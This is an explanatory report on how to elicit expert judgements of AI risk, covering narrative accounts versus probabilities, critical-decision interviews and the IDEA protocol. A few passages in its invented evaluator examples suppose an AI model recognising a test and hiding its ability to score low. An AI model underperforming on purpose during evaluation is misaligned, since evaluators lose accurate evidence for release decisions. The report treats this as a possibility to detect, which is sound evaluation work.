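# Eliciting expert judgements of AI risk: narrative framings and numerical probabilities

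## What does it mean to elicit an expert's judgement of AI risk?

Eliciting an expert's judgement of AI risk means recording what a knowledgeable person thinks about the harm an AI system could do, so that other people can examine and use that judgement. The record may be a description of what could go wrong and why, or a probability. Companies, regulators and researchers collect both.

Safety engineers have long treated risk as having more than one part. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 1981 definition by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, in which a risk has three parts: a scenario (what can happen), its likelihood, and its consequences. An account in words mostly supplies the scenario and the consequences, while a probability supplies the likelihood. Someone who has only one of the two therefore has only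 part of a risk judgement by this definition.

### Why AI risk assessment leans on experts

Some industries need expert opinion less because they can estimate risk by counting past failures. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, analysts split a reactor disaster into smaller events, such as a component failing or an operator making a mistake. They gave each event a probability and combined the probabilities using a diagram of which failures lead to which. The method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system could fail, and it works best when the parts have failed often enough to provide data on failure rates.

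AI systems meet neither condition well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists, gives three reasons. A general-purpose model can do so many things that nobody can list all its failures beforehand. Its successors improve quickly, so the odds of a given harm can shift suddenly. The harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and how well the target defends itself. Many of the harms that worry regulators most, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, have no series of past cases from which to estimate a frequency. Where incident records exist, they describe older systems than the one about to go on sale.

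Analysts can still draw on tests and incident records, and Jackson and colleagues describe the limits of each. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) indicates whether a model has a capability, but does not measure how likely anyone is to use it for harm or how much damage would follow. Incident records suffer from selective reporting and often lack detail. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities, for instance, do not typically note whether an attacker had help from AI, even when other sources confirm it. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, including criminals' work, it also gets harder to establish a baseline for how often attacks would succeed without it.

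Expert judgement fills the gap left by limited evidence, but eliciting it takes time and money, and experts' estimates are prone to well-known biases. Because of these biases, the workshop paper recommends a structured setting and an experienced facilitator. Expert judgement also depends on other evidence more than it seems to. Without test results or incidents to draw on, experts struggle to give an informed judgement, so it makes more sense to treat them as combining thin evidence than as replacing it.

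### The basic terms

*Elicitation* is a structured procedure for drawing out and recording a person's knowledge or judgement. For example, a regulator's staff might ask ten biosecurity specialists the same prepared questions about one model and write down their answers. The procedure can be an interview that takes the expert back through a real incident, or a protocol that leads step by step to a number. AI engineers also use the word in a different sense, to mean getting a model to show everything it can do.

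A *frame* is an expert's understanding of what kind of situation they are facing, and it determines what they count as evidence, what they expect and what they think could be done. When a model fails a hacking test, one evaluator may relax because they think the model is weak, while another may ask for more tests because they think it recognized the test and is hiding its ability.

A *narrative judgement* is a risk judgement given as an account of causes, cues and possible courses of events, without a number. For example, an evaluator might explain that a model could do the skilled work a small criminal gang lacks the staff for, and that the company's monitoring would miss it.

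A *subjective probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly a person expects an event, not how often it has happened. For example, an evaluator might give a probability of 0.04, or 4%, that criminals will use a certain model to shut down a hospital's computers within a year. Touzet and colleagues describe such figures as "degrees of belief", which analysts can revise using Bayesian statistics when new test results come in.

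A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The same evaluator might think it 40% likely that some gang makes a serious attempt with the model, and 10% likely that a shutdown follows if a gang does try. Multiplying the two gives the overall figure (the upright bar means "given"):

P(attempt and shutdown) = P(attempt) × P(shutdown | attempt) = 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04

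This small calculation already depends on a story about who does what and in which order. Touzet and colleagues insist that without a coherent scenario, nobody can say which events the conditional probabilities should connect.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an evaluator gives a 4% probability to each of 100 separate AI incidents and about four of them occur, she is well calibrated at that level. A single forecast can't show whether she is well calibrated. If she gives a 4% probability to a hospital's computers going down next month and they do go down, she may have been badly wrong, or her estimate may have been sound and an unlikely event happened.

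### One view of one model, stated twice

Suppose this evaluator has spent three weeks testing a new model that writes and runs code, and the company wants to know what she thinks before it releases the model.

She might give an account of the risk. The model finished, without hints, break-in exercises that its predecessor had failed. It did badly on two later exercises, but it wrote in its notes that the network looked artificial, so those low scores don't reassure her. She worries little about beginners, who would not know what to do with the results, or state hackers, who hardly need the help. She worries about criminals who have bought stolen passwords to a hospital network and lack the skilled staff to get any further. The company's monitoring would catch one account making many suspicious requests, but not the same work split over thirty accounts. She would worry much less if the company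 linked related accounts or held the coding tools back from new customers for a few months.

Or she might say "4% within a year", meaning the shutdown described above. A decision maker learns different things from the two versions.

| What the decision maker wants to know | From the account | From "4% within a year" |
|---|---|---|
| How the harm would come about | Stolen passwords, then skilled work by the model, spread over many accounts | Nothing |
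| How likely it is | Only that she takes it seriously | One chance in 25, in her opinion |
| How it compares with other risks | A matter of reading several accounts side by side | A direct comparison, if the other estimates cover similar harms and the same period |
| What would reduce it | Linking accounts, or delaying access for new customers | Nothing, unless she gives a second estimate that assumes the safeguard |
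| How much she knows | Three weeks of tests, two of which she distrusts | Nothing, unless she adds a range and her reasons |
| Whether her judgement was good | Parts of it are open to checking, such as the gap in the monitoring | A score, once she has made many such forecasts |

Expert judgements can be used in calculations when they are given as numbers. If a shutdown would cost €500 million, a 4% annual chance of one is an expected loss of €20 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance is then worth about €10 million a year, which the company can compare with the safeguard's price. Touzet and colleagues give this kind of comparison as one reason to quantify AI risk. They add that numbers help analysts find the step in a scenario where AI contributes most, make it easier to combine related risks and check them against data, and let experts state how confident they are in their judgements.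 They do not argue that numbers are more accurate, and they warn that people tend to give figures too much weight, especially when they look precise.

If a colleague who tried the model for one afternoon also says 4%, the figure alone does not distinguish that judgement from the expert's. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review of the methods that risk managers use, Kutej and Rass (2026) object to single probability estimates because such estimates show neither the range of plausible values nor the assumptions behind them. They separate uncertainty that comes from chance, which remains however much one learns, from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, which more testing can reduce. The 4% figure does not show how much of the uncertainty is of each kind. A decision maker who knew that most of it came from two suspect tests could order better tests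 before deciding.

The account has a weakness too, because it doesn't specify how much the safeguard would reduce the risk. "I would worry much less" might mean a fall from 4% to 3% or from 4% to almost nothing, and a company could spend a lot of money on the safeguard without ever finding out which.

### Three objects of judgement

"How risky is AI?" can be a question about a decision someone has to make now, a particular kind of harm in the next few years, or what eventually happens to humanity. People often treat these as the same question, but an answer to one is a poor guide to the others.

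A present decision is a choice about what to do with one system, such as whether a company should release a particular model next week, to whom, and with which safeguards. Most of the evidence is already available, including test results, the state of the monitoring and the list of customers. Companies that sign up to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with the most advanced general-purpose models, commit to going ahead with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. A probability can inform such a decision but cannot settle it, since somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

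A specified harm within a few years is an event with a size and a deadline. The size can be taken from SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, developers must assess risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. People can forecast, for example, whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause over $1 billion in damage before the end of 2029, and later check the result. The outcome depends on many models, attackers and defenders, so judging any single model addresses only a small part of the question.

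The question about humanity's long-run fate is whether advanced AI will eventually lead to human extinction, or to people permanently losing control over their future. People in the field give single probabilities for this, nicknamed "p(doom)". The question has a distant deadline or none, there are no earlier cases, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The answer also depends on what governments and companies do in the meantime, which the forecaster has to guess too.

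An expert can hold quite different views on the three without contradicting herself. She may put the chance of eventual catastrophe at 10% and still approve today's release because today's model is too weak to matter. Or she may think catastrophe very unlikely and still refuse the release because the monitoring does not work. Loose wording hides such differences. The Commission's chapter lists loss of control as a risk that every signatory must assess, and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". That description covers both an agent that ignores a single stop command and the end of all human control. An expert who answers "4%" to a question about loss of control could mean either.

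### Who asks, and what the EU Code requires

AI companies ask experts to judge AI risk when deciding on releases, and researchers ask them to do so in surveys and workshops. These requests increasingly have legal backing. California requires developers to publish risk assessments, and New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to have safety frameworks for severe harms. At the Seoul summit, 16 developers also signed voluntary safety commitments.

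The EU's demands are the most detailed of these. Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Those duties are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*).

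Signatories commit to two steps that roughly match the account and the number. In "systemic risk modelling" they work out the pathways by which large-scale harm could arise from the model, building on written scenarios. In "systemic risk estimation" they estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. Both steps require methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code's glossary defines this phrase as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", but the entry names no method, and the glossary explains "best practice" as whatever the providers themselves accept as best. Jackson and colleagues write that the Code does not define "state of the art". Despite the glossary entry, their complaint is right in substance, because the definition does not tell a company how to question its experts.

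A signatory also doesn't have to produce a number. Under the European Commission's text, estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Its examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls risk modelling and estimation a major advance on what companies had been doing. That seems fair for modelling, which companies had often neglected, but how much estimation advances depends on which format a company picks.

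The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office a detailed justification, before a model goes on the market, for why its risks are acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the next risk level they have defined. These estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and must include the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. The Code lists expert interviews and panels only as one of eight suggested ways to gather background information, and sets no rules for running them.

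This freedom makes the results hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' biological risk evaluations differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena sees a deeper problem in the choices that come before any result: what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and when to stop testing. In this report's terms, these choices are part of the frame. She argues that nothing compels providers to disclose them as decisions. That is a little too strong for companies that have signed the Code, because they commit to keeping track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and showing them to the AI Office on request. But they do not have to record these decisions in a common format, so an official who asks two companies why they stopped testing may get answers that she cannot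 compare.

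## How does a critical-decision interview bring out an expert's frame?

Asking experts directly how they understand a situation often yields little, because much of what they know has become automatic and they have never had to put it into words. In the critical decision method, an interviewer instead takes the expert back through one real, difficult incident several times. The interviewer uses prepared questions, called probes, to find out what she noticed, what she took it to mean and what else she could have done. Psychologists developed the method in the 1980s with American fire officers, and what the officers told them shaped much of its form.

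### Fire officers who did not compare options

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein's small company began studying, under a US Army contract, how people decide within seconds when lives are at stake. In the standard theory, decision analysis, a decision maker lists the possible actions, gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each action and picks the highest total. The researchers doubted that anyone could do this at a fire. They guessed that fire commanders would compare just two options, and thought this was a radical idea.

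*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire officers about 32 incidents. The officers had 23 years' experience on average. The researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. At 127 of them, the officer recognized a familiar type of situation, which the researchers call a prototype, and took the usual action for it. Officers consciously compared options at only 18, eight of which came from a single fire, a week-long blaze at an oil pumping station unlike anything the local crews had seen.

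These counts are less certain than they look. The officers rarely felt that they had chosen between alternatives, so the researchers often had to find the alternatives for them, sometimes by asking what a novice might be foolish enough to try. If the researchers had looked harder for such options, they would have found more decision points, and probably a higher share of recognition. However, their questioning was biased against the result they got. They looked first for rules and comparisons and tried other descriptions only when an officer could not supply any, yet the officers kept insisting that they had not weighed one option against another.

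The researchers called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. When an expert recognizes a situation as typical, she also knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what people normally do. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, distinguish three forms of the process.

In the automatic form, the expert acts at once. For example, a commander realizes that a laundry chute fire has spread through the top floor of an apartment building and calls for more crews.

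In the verified form, the expert has time to imagine the action before ordering it. One rescue commander found an unconscious driver in a crashed car whose roof supports had been severed. Firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic tool that pries metal apart. The commander mentally rehearsed pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out at least twice, then gave the order.

In the serial form, the expert considers several actions, one after the other. The commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped off a highway overpass and was hanging from the metal supports of a sign. He thought of a rescue harness and then of a rescue strap, but both attach from the front and she was lying face down. He couldn't think of a simple way to adapt the strap. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, and ordered his crew to use one. All this took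 him less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side. But firefighters wear the belt over thick coats, and the slender woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realized only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better.

The model explains how an experienced person can find a workable action very quickly. It does not guarantee that the action is right, and Klein and colleagues did not set out to judge whether their officers' decisions were correct. Whether an expert's recognition deserves trust depends on the conditions in which they learned it. The model also has no step for assigning a probability, which decision analysis needs from the start.

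### Why the interviewer asks about a hard case

These officers mostly chose by recognizing the situation rather than comparing options. Their skill lay in how they read the situation, so the interviewer has to ask about that instead of asking for the options and how much weight each consideration got. This interest in how experienced people decide in real settings grew into a research tradition called naturalistic decision making. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, contrasts it with laboratory studies, which usually exclude high stakes, time pressure, changing conditions and highly experienced people.

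The method looks for incidents that were unusual but not wholly new, and that someone handled well only because of experience. Klein and MacGregor reason that experts handle routine cases too automatically to say much about them, and that in a wholly new kind of case an expert is a novice like everyone else. The pumping station fire was close to wholly new, and its commanders struggled for two days before spending a third day just planning.

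One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues inferred that he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they do in a typical house fire. A routine fire would have given him no reason to notice that he had such expectations. However, this explanation came from the researchers rather than the officer, which is a difficulty with the whole method.

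### The interview, step by step

An interview takes about two hours. Klein and colleagues recorded theirs and preferred to send two interviewers, because it was hard for one person to follow the story and ask questions about it at the same time.

The interviewer and the expert begin by choosing an incident, preferably a recent one, in which someone less experienced might have failed. Klein and MacGregor also look for incidents that include mistakes, because they find these informative about how people use their knowledge.

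The expert then tells the whole story while the interviewer listens, interrupting only occasionally to ask for clarification. This lets the expert decide what matters. One fire chief described an overturned tanker full of jet fuel, burning on a highway ramp in the morning rush hour, with a second tanker about fifty feet behind it. He had never dealt with a tanker fire. He felt relieved when he saw that the tank had split lengthwise, because a tank broken in half would have been more likely to explode. An interviewer with a fixed questionnaire would probably not have thought to ask how the tank had split.

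Next, the interviewer and expert build a timeline of events, noting what information was available at each point. People often recount events out of order, and arranging them in sequence exposes gaps and contradictions. Going through the incident again from a different point in time also helps people remember more, as research on eyewitnesses had found. The interviewer can compare the timeline with written incident reports where these exist, and usually lets the expert draw a map.

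On the next pass, the interviewer looks for changes in how the expert understood the situation. Sometimes new information makes the existing goals more specific, which Klein and MacGregor call an elaboration. In a shift, the expert replaces the old goals with new ones. For example, the commander in one laundry-chute fire had sent a hose to the second floor, expecting to contain the flames. When he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front of the building, he realized how far the fire must have travelled and made rescuing the residents his main goal.

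In the last pass, the interviewer goes through the decision points and asks what else the expert considered, or what a less experienced person might have done, and what the reasons against it were. In a simple house fire, one commander had sent a hose crew in through the building. The interviewers asked about sending it round the back, which might have been faster. He had never considered it, because water from the back would drive the fire further into the house. But he said it might be right if nobody was inside, if the house was not worth saving or if the buildings next door were in danger. The apparently simple rule "hit the source of the fire" depended on several judgements about the situation.

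Throughout their interviews, Klein and colleagues asked what the officer had been seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment, rather than simply asking "why". The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often cannot report what caused their own behaviour, and asking only "why" encourages them to make up a plausible reason.

### The probes

Klein and MacGregor list eight types of probe, with examples from several studies.

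| Probe | What the interviewer wants to learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Other ways to understand the situation or to act | A harness, a strap or a ladder belt for a rescue |
| Cues | What the expert saw, heard or otherwise sensed | The colour of smoke as a sign of how hot a fire is |
| Causal factors | What drives events and limits what anyone can achieve | The construction of a roof, which affects whether a crew can go onto it |
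| Goal shifts | A radical change in the expert's view of the situation | The fire is too advanced to put out, so the residents must leave immediately |
| Analogues | An earlier case that resembles part of this one | A billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away |
| Errors | Misjudgements that the expert admits | A trainee tank officer's poor lookout position, chosen without a sense of what other crews and the enemy could see |
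| Hypotheticals | What might have happened but did not | The course of a wildfire if the officer had not acted |
| Desired data | Missing information that would have helped | More exact positions for enemy and friendly forces |

A commander at an apartment fire saw a billboard near the roof, remembered an earlier billboard collapse and ordered the crowd to move back. The analogue helped him spot one danger, but not work out what kind of fire he was facing. The researchers had expected many such cases and found only three. They suspect that after hundreds of similar fires, individual memories merge into a general idea of what a house fire is like. If so, an expert who cannot name a precedent may still be drawing on many past cases.

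Hypothetical questions bring out expectations that the expert had no reason to mention. For example, when an officer explains what would have happened without his order, he also reveals what he thought the order would prevent.

The method can also include rating scales. The fireground interview guide included questions about how confident the officer was in his information (low, medium or high) and how much time pressure he felt (from 1 to 4). Neither rating was the probability of an event.

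### From the story to a record

The interviewers turn the conversation into documents that other people can use. One of these is a critical cue inventory, which lists the information and sensory cues the expert relied on. Klein and MacGregor describe an inventory from a study of paramedics that covered signs of a heart attack that appear before the standard symptoms. It became the basis for a training video. Such lists can contain cues that textbooks lack. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* recounts a 1993 study of 22 experienced neonatal intensive care nurses, who could spot dangerous infections in babies before blood tests confirmed them. Some of the nurses' cues had not yet appeared in the nursing literature.

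The situation assessment record tracks the expert's understanding over time. It starts with her first view of the situation, including the cues and goals, and lists the decisions she based on it. Each elaboration or shift in that view begins a new stage with its own cues, goals and decisions. A reader can then see which understanding each decision depended on, and which decisions would have to change if that understanding was wrong.

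The plain stories are useful too. Klein and MacGregor found that many administrators preferred them to tables. After reading short cases about data analysts, one sponsor gave up a plan to build software to imitate the analysts' expertise.

Klein and colleagues did not organize the fireground study around the word "frame", but Gary Klein's later *Data-Frame Theory* describes what such a record follows. According to the theory, people make sense of events by fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. The frame explains the data so far and guides the search for more. Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, adds that a frame defines things by explaining how they relate to other things. In the laundry-chute fire, the front stairway had little importance while the commander was trying to put the fire out. Once he was trying to get people out of the building, the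 stairway became an escape route in his new frame, and he assigned crews to keep it clear.

People can build a frame, add detail to it, question it when something does not fit, or replace it. *How Experts Sensemake*, a discussion on the Commoncog forum, says that experts and novices do these things in the same way. A forum post is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but if the claim is right, experts differ from novices in which frames they have and in what makes them doubt one. The officer in the hot, quiet house began to doubt his frame before he had another to replace it.

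Two experts can also frame the same facts differently. When a restaurant fire threatened a downtown high-rise, the commander gave up the building, along with several others, and moved his crews to the alleys where they could stop the fire spreading. A subordinate sharply disagreed and wanted to keep fighting the original fire. More information about the flames might not have settled their argument, because the commander was trying to save a city block and the subordinate was trying to save a building.

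### An invented interview about a delayed release

Researchers have used the method in work fairly close to AI testing. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes its use with programmers who are expert at debugging complex computer systems. The following invented interview with an AI evaluator shows how the probes could work in her field.

Eight months before she put the chance of a hospital shutdown at 4%, the evaluator had advised her company to delay the release of a different model. The release was due on a Thursday. On the Monday, the model solved 9 of 40 break-in exercises, while its predecessor had solved 22. Under the company's rules, a model that scored below 20 needed no extra safeguards, so her colleagues were pleased, but the result looked wrong to her. By Wednesday she had written a one-line memo in which she called the test invalid and recommended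 a two-week delay. The company's files contain nothing else about her reasons.

The interviewer listens to her story, draws up a timeline with her and then starts on the probes.

The interviewer asks about *cues* by asking what first bothered her. She says the model's scores on ordinary programming had gone up, and in her experience the two kinds of score rise together. Then she saw that most of the failed attempts had ended within three minutes. A model that can't do a task usually keeps trying for much longer.

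The *causal factors* probe is about what could have produced this pattern. She had considered three explanations: safety training had made the model refuse, the model was hiding its ability, or the test was broken. Refusals would have shown up in the logs, and she found none. Hiding was harder to rule out, but nearly every failed attempt broke off just after a command that returned a lot of text, which made her suspect a technical fault.

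She has an *analogue* ready from years before, when a full disk produced a row of zeros in another test and her team spent a day discussing what the zeros implied about the model. Since then she has checked the equipment early.

On *options*, she says that repeating all 40 exercises properly would have taken a week. Instead, she reran six with a higher limit on how much text the model could receive, and it solved five. She thinks a less experienced evaluator would have repeated the faulty test, got 9 again and taken that as confirmation.

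The interviewer then poses a *hypothetical*, asking what she would have done if the score had been 19 instead of 9. She thinks for a while and says she would probably have approved the release.

For *desired data*, she wishes the company had run one exercise with a known solution before every test, which would have exposed the fault in ten minutes.

The situation assessment record might look like this:

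| Stage | Cues | Her understanding | Goal | Decision, and the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday afternoon | 9 of 40 solved, although programming scores rose | Perhaps a weak model, but the scores don't fit together | Confirm that the model is below the limit | Read the logs; she could have accepted the score |
| Tuesday (elaboration) | Very short attempts that break off after long outputs | Probably a faulty test, possibly a model hiding its ability | Confirm the score by finding out why the attempts stopped | Redo six exercises; she could have repeated the whole test unchanged |
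| Wednesday (shift) | Five of six solved with a higher text limit | The score is no evidence of weakness | Keep the company from relying on the score | Advise a two-week delay; she could have advised releasing the model with a warning |

The company can apply the reasons in the record to its next model, whereas the memo's advice applied only once. The most useful part of the record may be her admission about the score of 19, that she noticed the fault because the drop was so large, so she could have missed a smaller one. A routine check with a known solution would catch such faults without depending on her instincts. The interview also helps explain why two low scores did not reassure her eight months later.

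The company still does not know how often tests go wrong in this way or how much risk the delay avoided, and none of the probes calls for a figure.

### Memory and hindsight

Suppose the repeated test eventually showed the model solving 27 of the 40 exercises. The evaluator now knows she was right, and may remember being surer than she was. If the interviewer finds a message from that Monday evening in which she wrote that the model might "just be worse at this", it can serve as evidence of her doubt. Fire officers seldom left such records. AI evaluators work with logs and written messages, so their interviewers should find it easier to check an account if the employer allows access.

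Klein and MacGregor usually look for incidents from the previous three months, but in the original fireground study 21 of the 32 incidents were older than that, and 11 were more than three years old. The researchers found the officers' memories detailed and vivid, but vivid memories can be wrong, and the study did not systematically compare the accounts with independent records. Klein and MacGregor also mention that experts who read the finished reports were nearly always pleased with their accuracy. This is decent evidence that the interviewers understood what they heard, but only weak evidence that the officers remembered the fires correctly.

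Memory affects the choice of incident as well. Klein and MacGregor note that striking or recent events come to mind more easily, and that experts enjoy telling the stories they are proudest of. Such stories can therefore show that a certain danger or cue exists, but their number is a poor guide to how common it is. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US government's healthcare research agency to the older interview technique from which this one developed, warns that staff may be reluctant to take part when someone might scrutinize their performance. An evaluator who once approved a model that later caused trouble would have a similar reason to hold back.

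### What the interviewer adds

An interview record contains both the expert's words and the interviewer's interpretation. Klein and colleagues call their analysis of decision points "largely inferential". They often inferred how an officer had made a choice, and they judged time pressure mostly from the timeline. Two people would have to code the same interview separately to measure how far such inferences depend on the coder. Klein and colleagues made no formal comparison of this kind because coding one incident took three to seven hours. Instead, team members read and criticized each other's work, which catches slips but may miss errors that come from a theory they share. The AHRQ guide also lists questionable reliability as a drawback of the older technique.

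Researchers' theories influence what they find in an interview through the categories they choose for coding the answers. Plant and Stanton, in *A Qualitative Exploration of Critical Incidents*, interviewed 20 helicopter pilots with the critical decision method but coded the answers using a different model, which separates the pilot's mental schemas, the pilot's actions and information from the world. Fireground researchers would have looked for prototypes and shifts in the same transcripts. Both readings may be true, but finding prototypes after looking for them does not show that the expert's mind works that way. Klein and colleagues offered their data as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for their model.

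Price, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, adapted the method for scientists, engineers and doctors and found the same 29 decisions across their fields. They concentrated on which decisions people had to make, since interviews about the past reveal this more readily than how people made them. By that standard, the company can be fairly confident that the evaluator decided to read the logs before approving the model, but less confident that the programming scores prompted her to.

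### Cost, numbers of experts and missing incidents

Coding the 32 fireground incidents took three to seven hours each, or roughly 100 to 220 hours in total, on top of the interviews. Studies therefore tend to be small. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* describes 22 nurses, Plant and Stanton interviewed 20 pilots, and *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment* draws on 16 firefighters. A small group is enough to discover a cue that nobody had written down, but it gives little evidence of how many other experts use the cue, or whether those who do are right more often, which takes a separate study with known outcomes.

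The need for a past incident is a more serious restriction for AI risk. It causes little trouble for decisions about one model, because evaluators have already approved, delayed and restricted models and can describe what they saw. For a billion-dollar cyberattack in the next few years, an interviewer could ask about smaller attacks and near misses, then use hypotheticals to explore what would have made them worse. For human extinction or a permanent loss of control, there is no past incident. An interviewer can still ask experts what they imagine, and their answers may be thoughtful, but there would be no timeline to reconstruct, no remembered cues and no records to check the answers against. Most experts would be in the position of the commanders at the pumping station, but with no consultants to call who had seen a similar event before.

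## How is an expert's judgement turned into a probability?

An organization that wants a probability usually follows an elicitation protocol, which is a written procedure for questioning several experts and combining their answers. Simply asking people for a number is risky because they tend to stay close to any figure they have just heard, defer to senior colleagues and overestimate how much they know.

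IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is one such protocol. It grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) explains how to run it. Researchers have also used it in engineering and political forecasting, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

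### The IDEA protocol, step by step

Suppose the company in the earlier example wants a panel to judge whether criminals will use its new model to shut down a hospital's computers within a year.

The company's staff first have to define the event so clearly that people who disagree about AI would agree afterwards on whether it had happened. "Shut down" could mean an hour without email or a month without patient records. They could instead ask, "If the company releases the model in January 2027, will an EU hospital lose access to its patient records for at least 24 hours before the end of the year, in an attack that police or a national cybersecurity agency publicly link to the model?" Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check such questions for ambiguity. Even a clear question can miss part of what the company cares about. Here,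 an attack counts as a "no" if nobody discovers the model's role, so the panel's answer should be lower than the chance of an actual attack.

The staff then recruit the panel. Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 experts, although more than 6 to 12 improves the results only slightly. They advise seeking people with varied backgrounds, because experience, publications and reputation are poor predictors of who will estimate well.

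Protocols differ on when experts should see the evidence. In IDEA, staff hold back most background material until after the first estimates, so that everyone starts from their own reasoning and not from the same figure in a briefing paper. In the Sheffield method, which O'Hagan (2019) describes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, experts review a shared dossier before estimating anything, because people otherwise rely too much on recent evidence and on their own work. Both concerns are reasonable, and O'Hagan knows of no experiments good enough to show which protocol is most accurate.

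In the IDEA protocol, each expert then privately gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes makes experts consider reasons for both a low and a high figure before choosing one. The word "plausible" discourages them from giving 0% and 100% as the extremes, a range that would be uninformative because it includes every possible answer.

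Next, the experts see everyone's estimates under code names and discuss them. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the probability high or low. The experts don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant to share evidence and find out whether they have understood the question differently. They then privately estimate again, and an analyst averages their lowest, highest and best figures separately.

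An invented panel, kept to four people for brevity, might give these answers:

| Expert | First round: lowest, best, highest | Second round: lowest, best, highest | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator | 1%, 4%, 12% | 1%, 4%, 10% | Learned that many hospitals keep offline copies of their records |
| Hospital security manager | 5%, 20%, 40% | 2%, 6%, 15% | Had been counting attacks that used any AI model |
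| Criminologist | 0.5%, 2%, 5% | 0.5%, 3%, 8% | Learned that the company's monitoring can miss work split over many accounts |
| Police analyst | 0.5%, 1%, 3% | 0.5%, 1%, 3% | No change |
| Average | 1.75%, 6.75%, 15% | 1%, 3.5%, 9% | |

Most of the fall in the average best guess comes from the security manager, who had been answering a different question. Hemming and colleagues give a real example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave best guesses of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, compared with a true density of 0.14.

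Preparing for the procedure takes two weeks to four months, and a panel then needs two to six weeks to answer up to about 30 questions.

### Combining 1% and 50%

How an analyst combines the estimates matters little when experts roughly agree, but it can matter a lot when they disagree, such as when one expert puts the chance of the hospital shutdown at 1% and another at 50%.

The arithmetic mean is (1% + 50%) / 2 = 25.5%. This is the right answer if one of the two experts understands the situation correctly and the company has no idea which. The company is then equally likely to face a 1% risk or a 50% risk.

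The geometric mean of odds gives a much lower figure. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 1% is 1/99 and 50% is 1. The analyst multiplies the two odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability:

√(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.1005, and 0.1005 / 1.1005 ≈ 9%

This rule makes more sense if both experts are looking at the same situation and differ in how strongly they read the evidence. In Bayesian statistics, new evidence multiplies the odds. If a new test result triples both experts' odds, their combined odds triple too, whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after the experts update. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. The same test result gives 51% if the analyst averages first and 39% if the experts update first.

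The geometric rule depends heavily on experts meaning exactly the very small probabilities they state. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric result would fall from 9% to about 1%. An expert who said 0% would make the combined figure zero, whatever the others thought. If a shutdown costs €500 million, the expected loss from the original pair of estimates is about €128 million under the arithmetic rule and €46 million under the geometric one.

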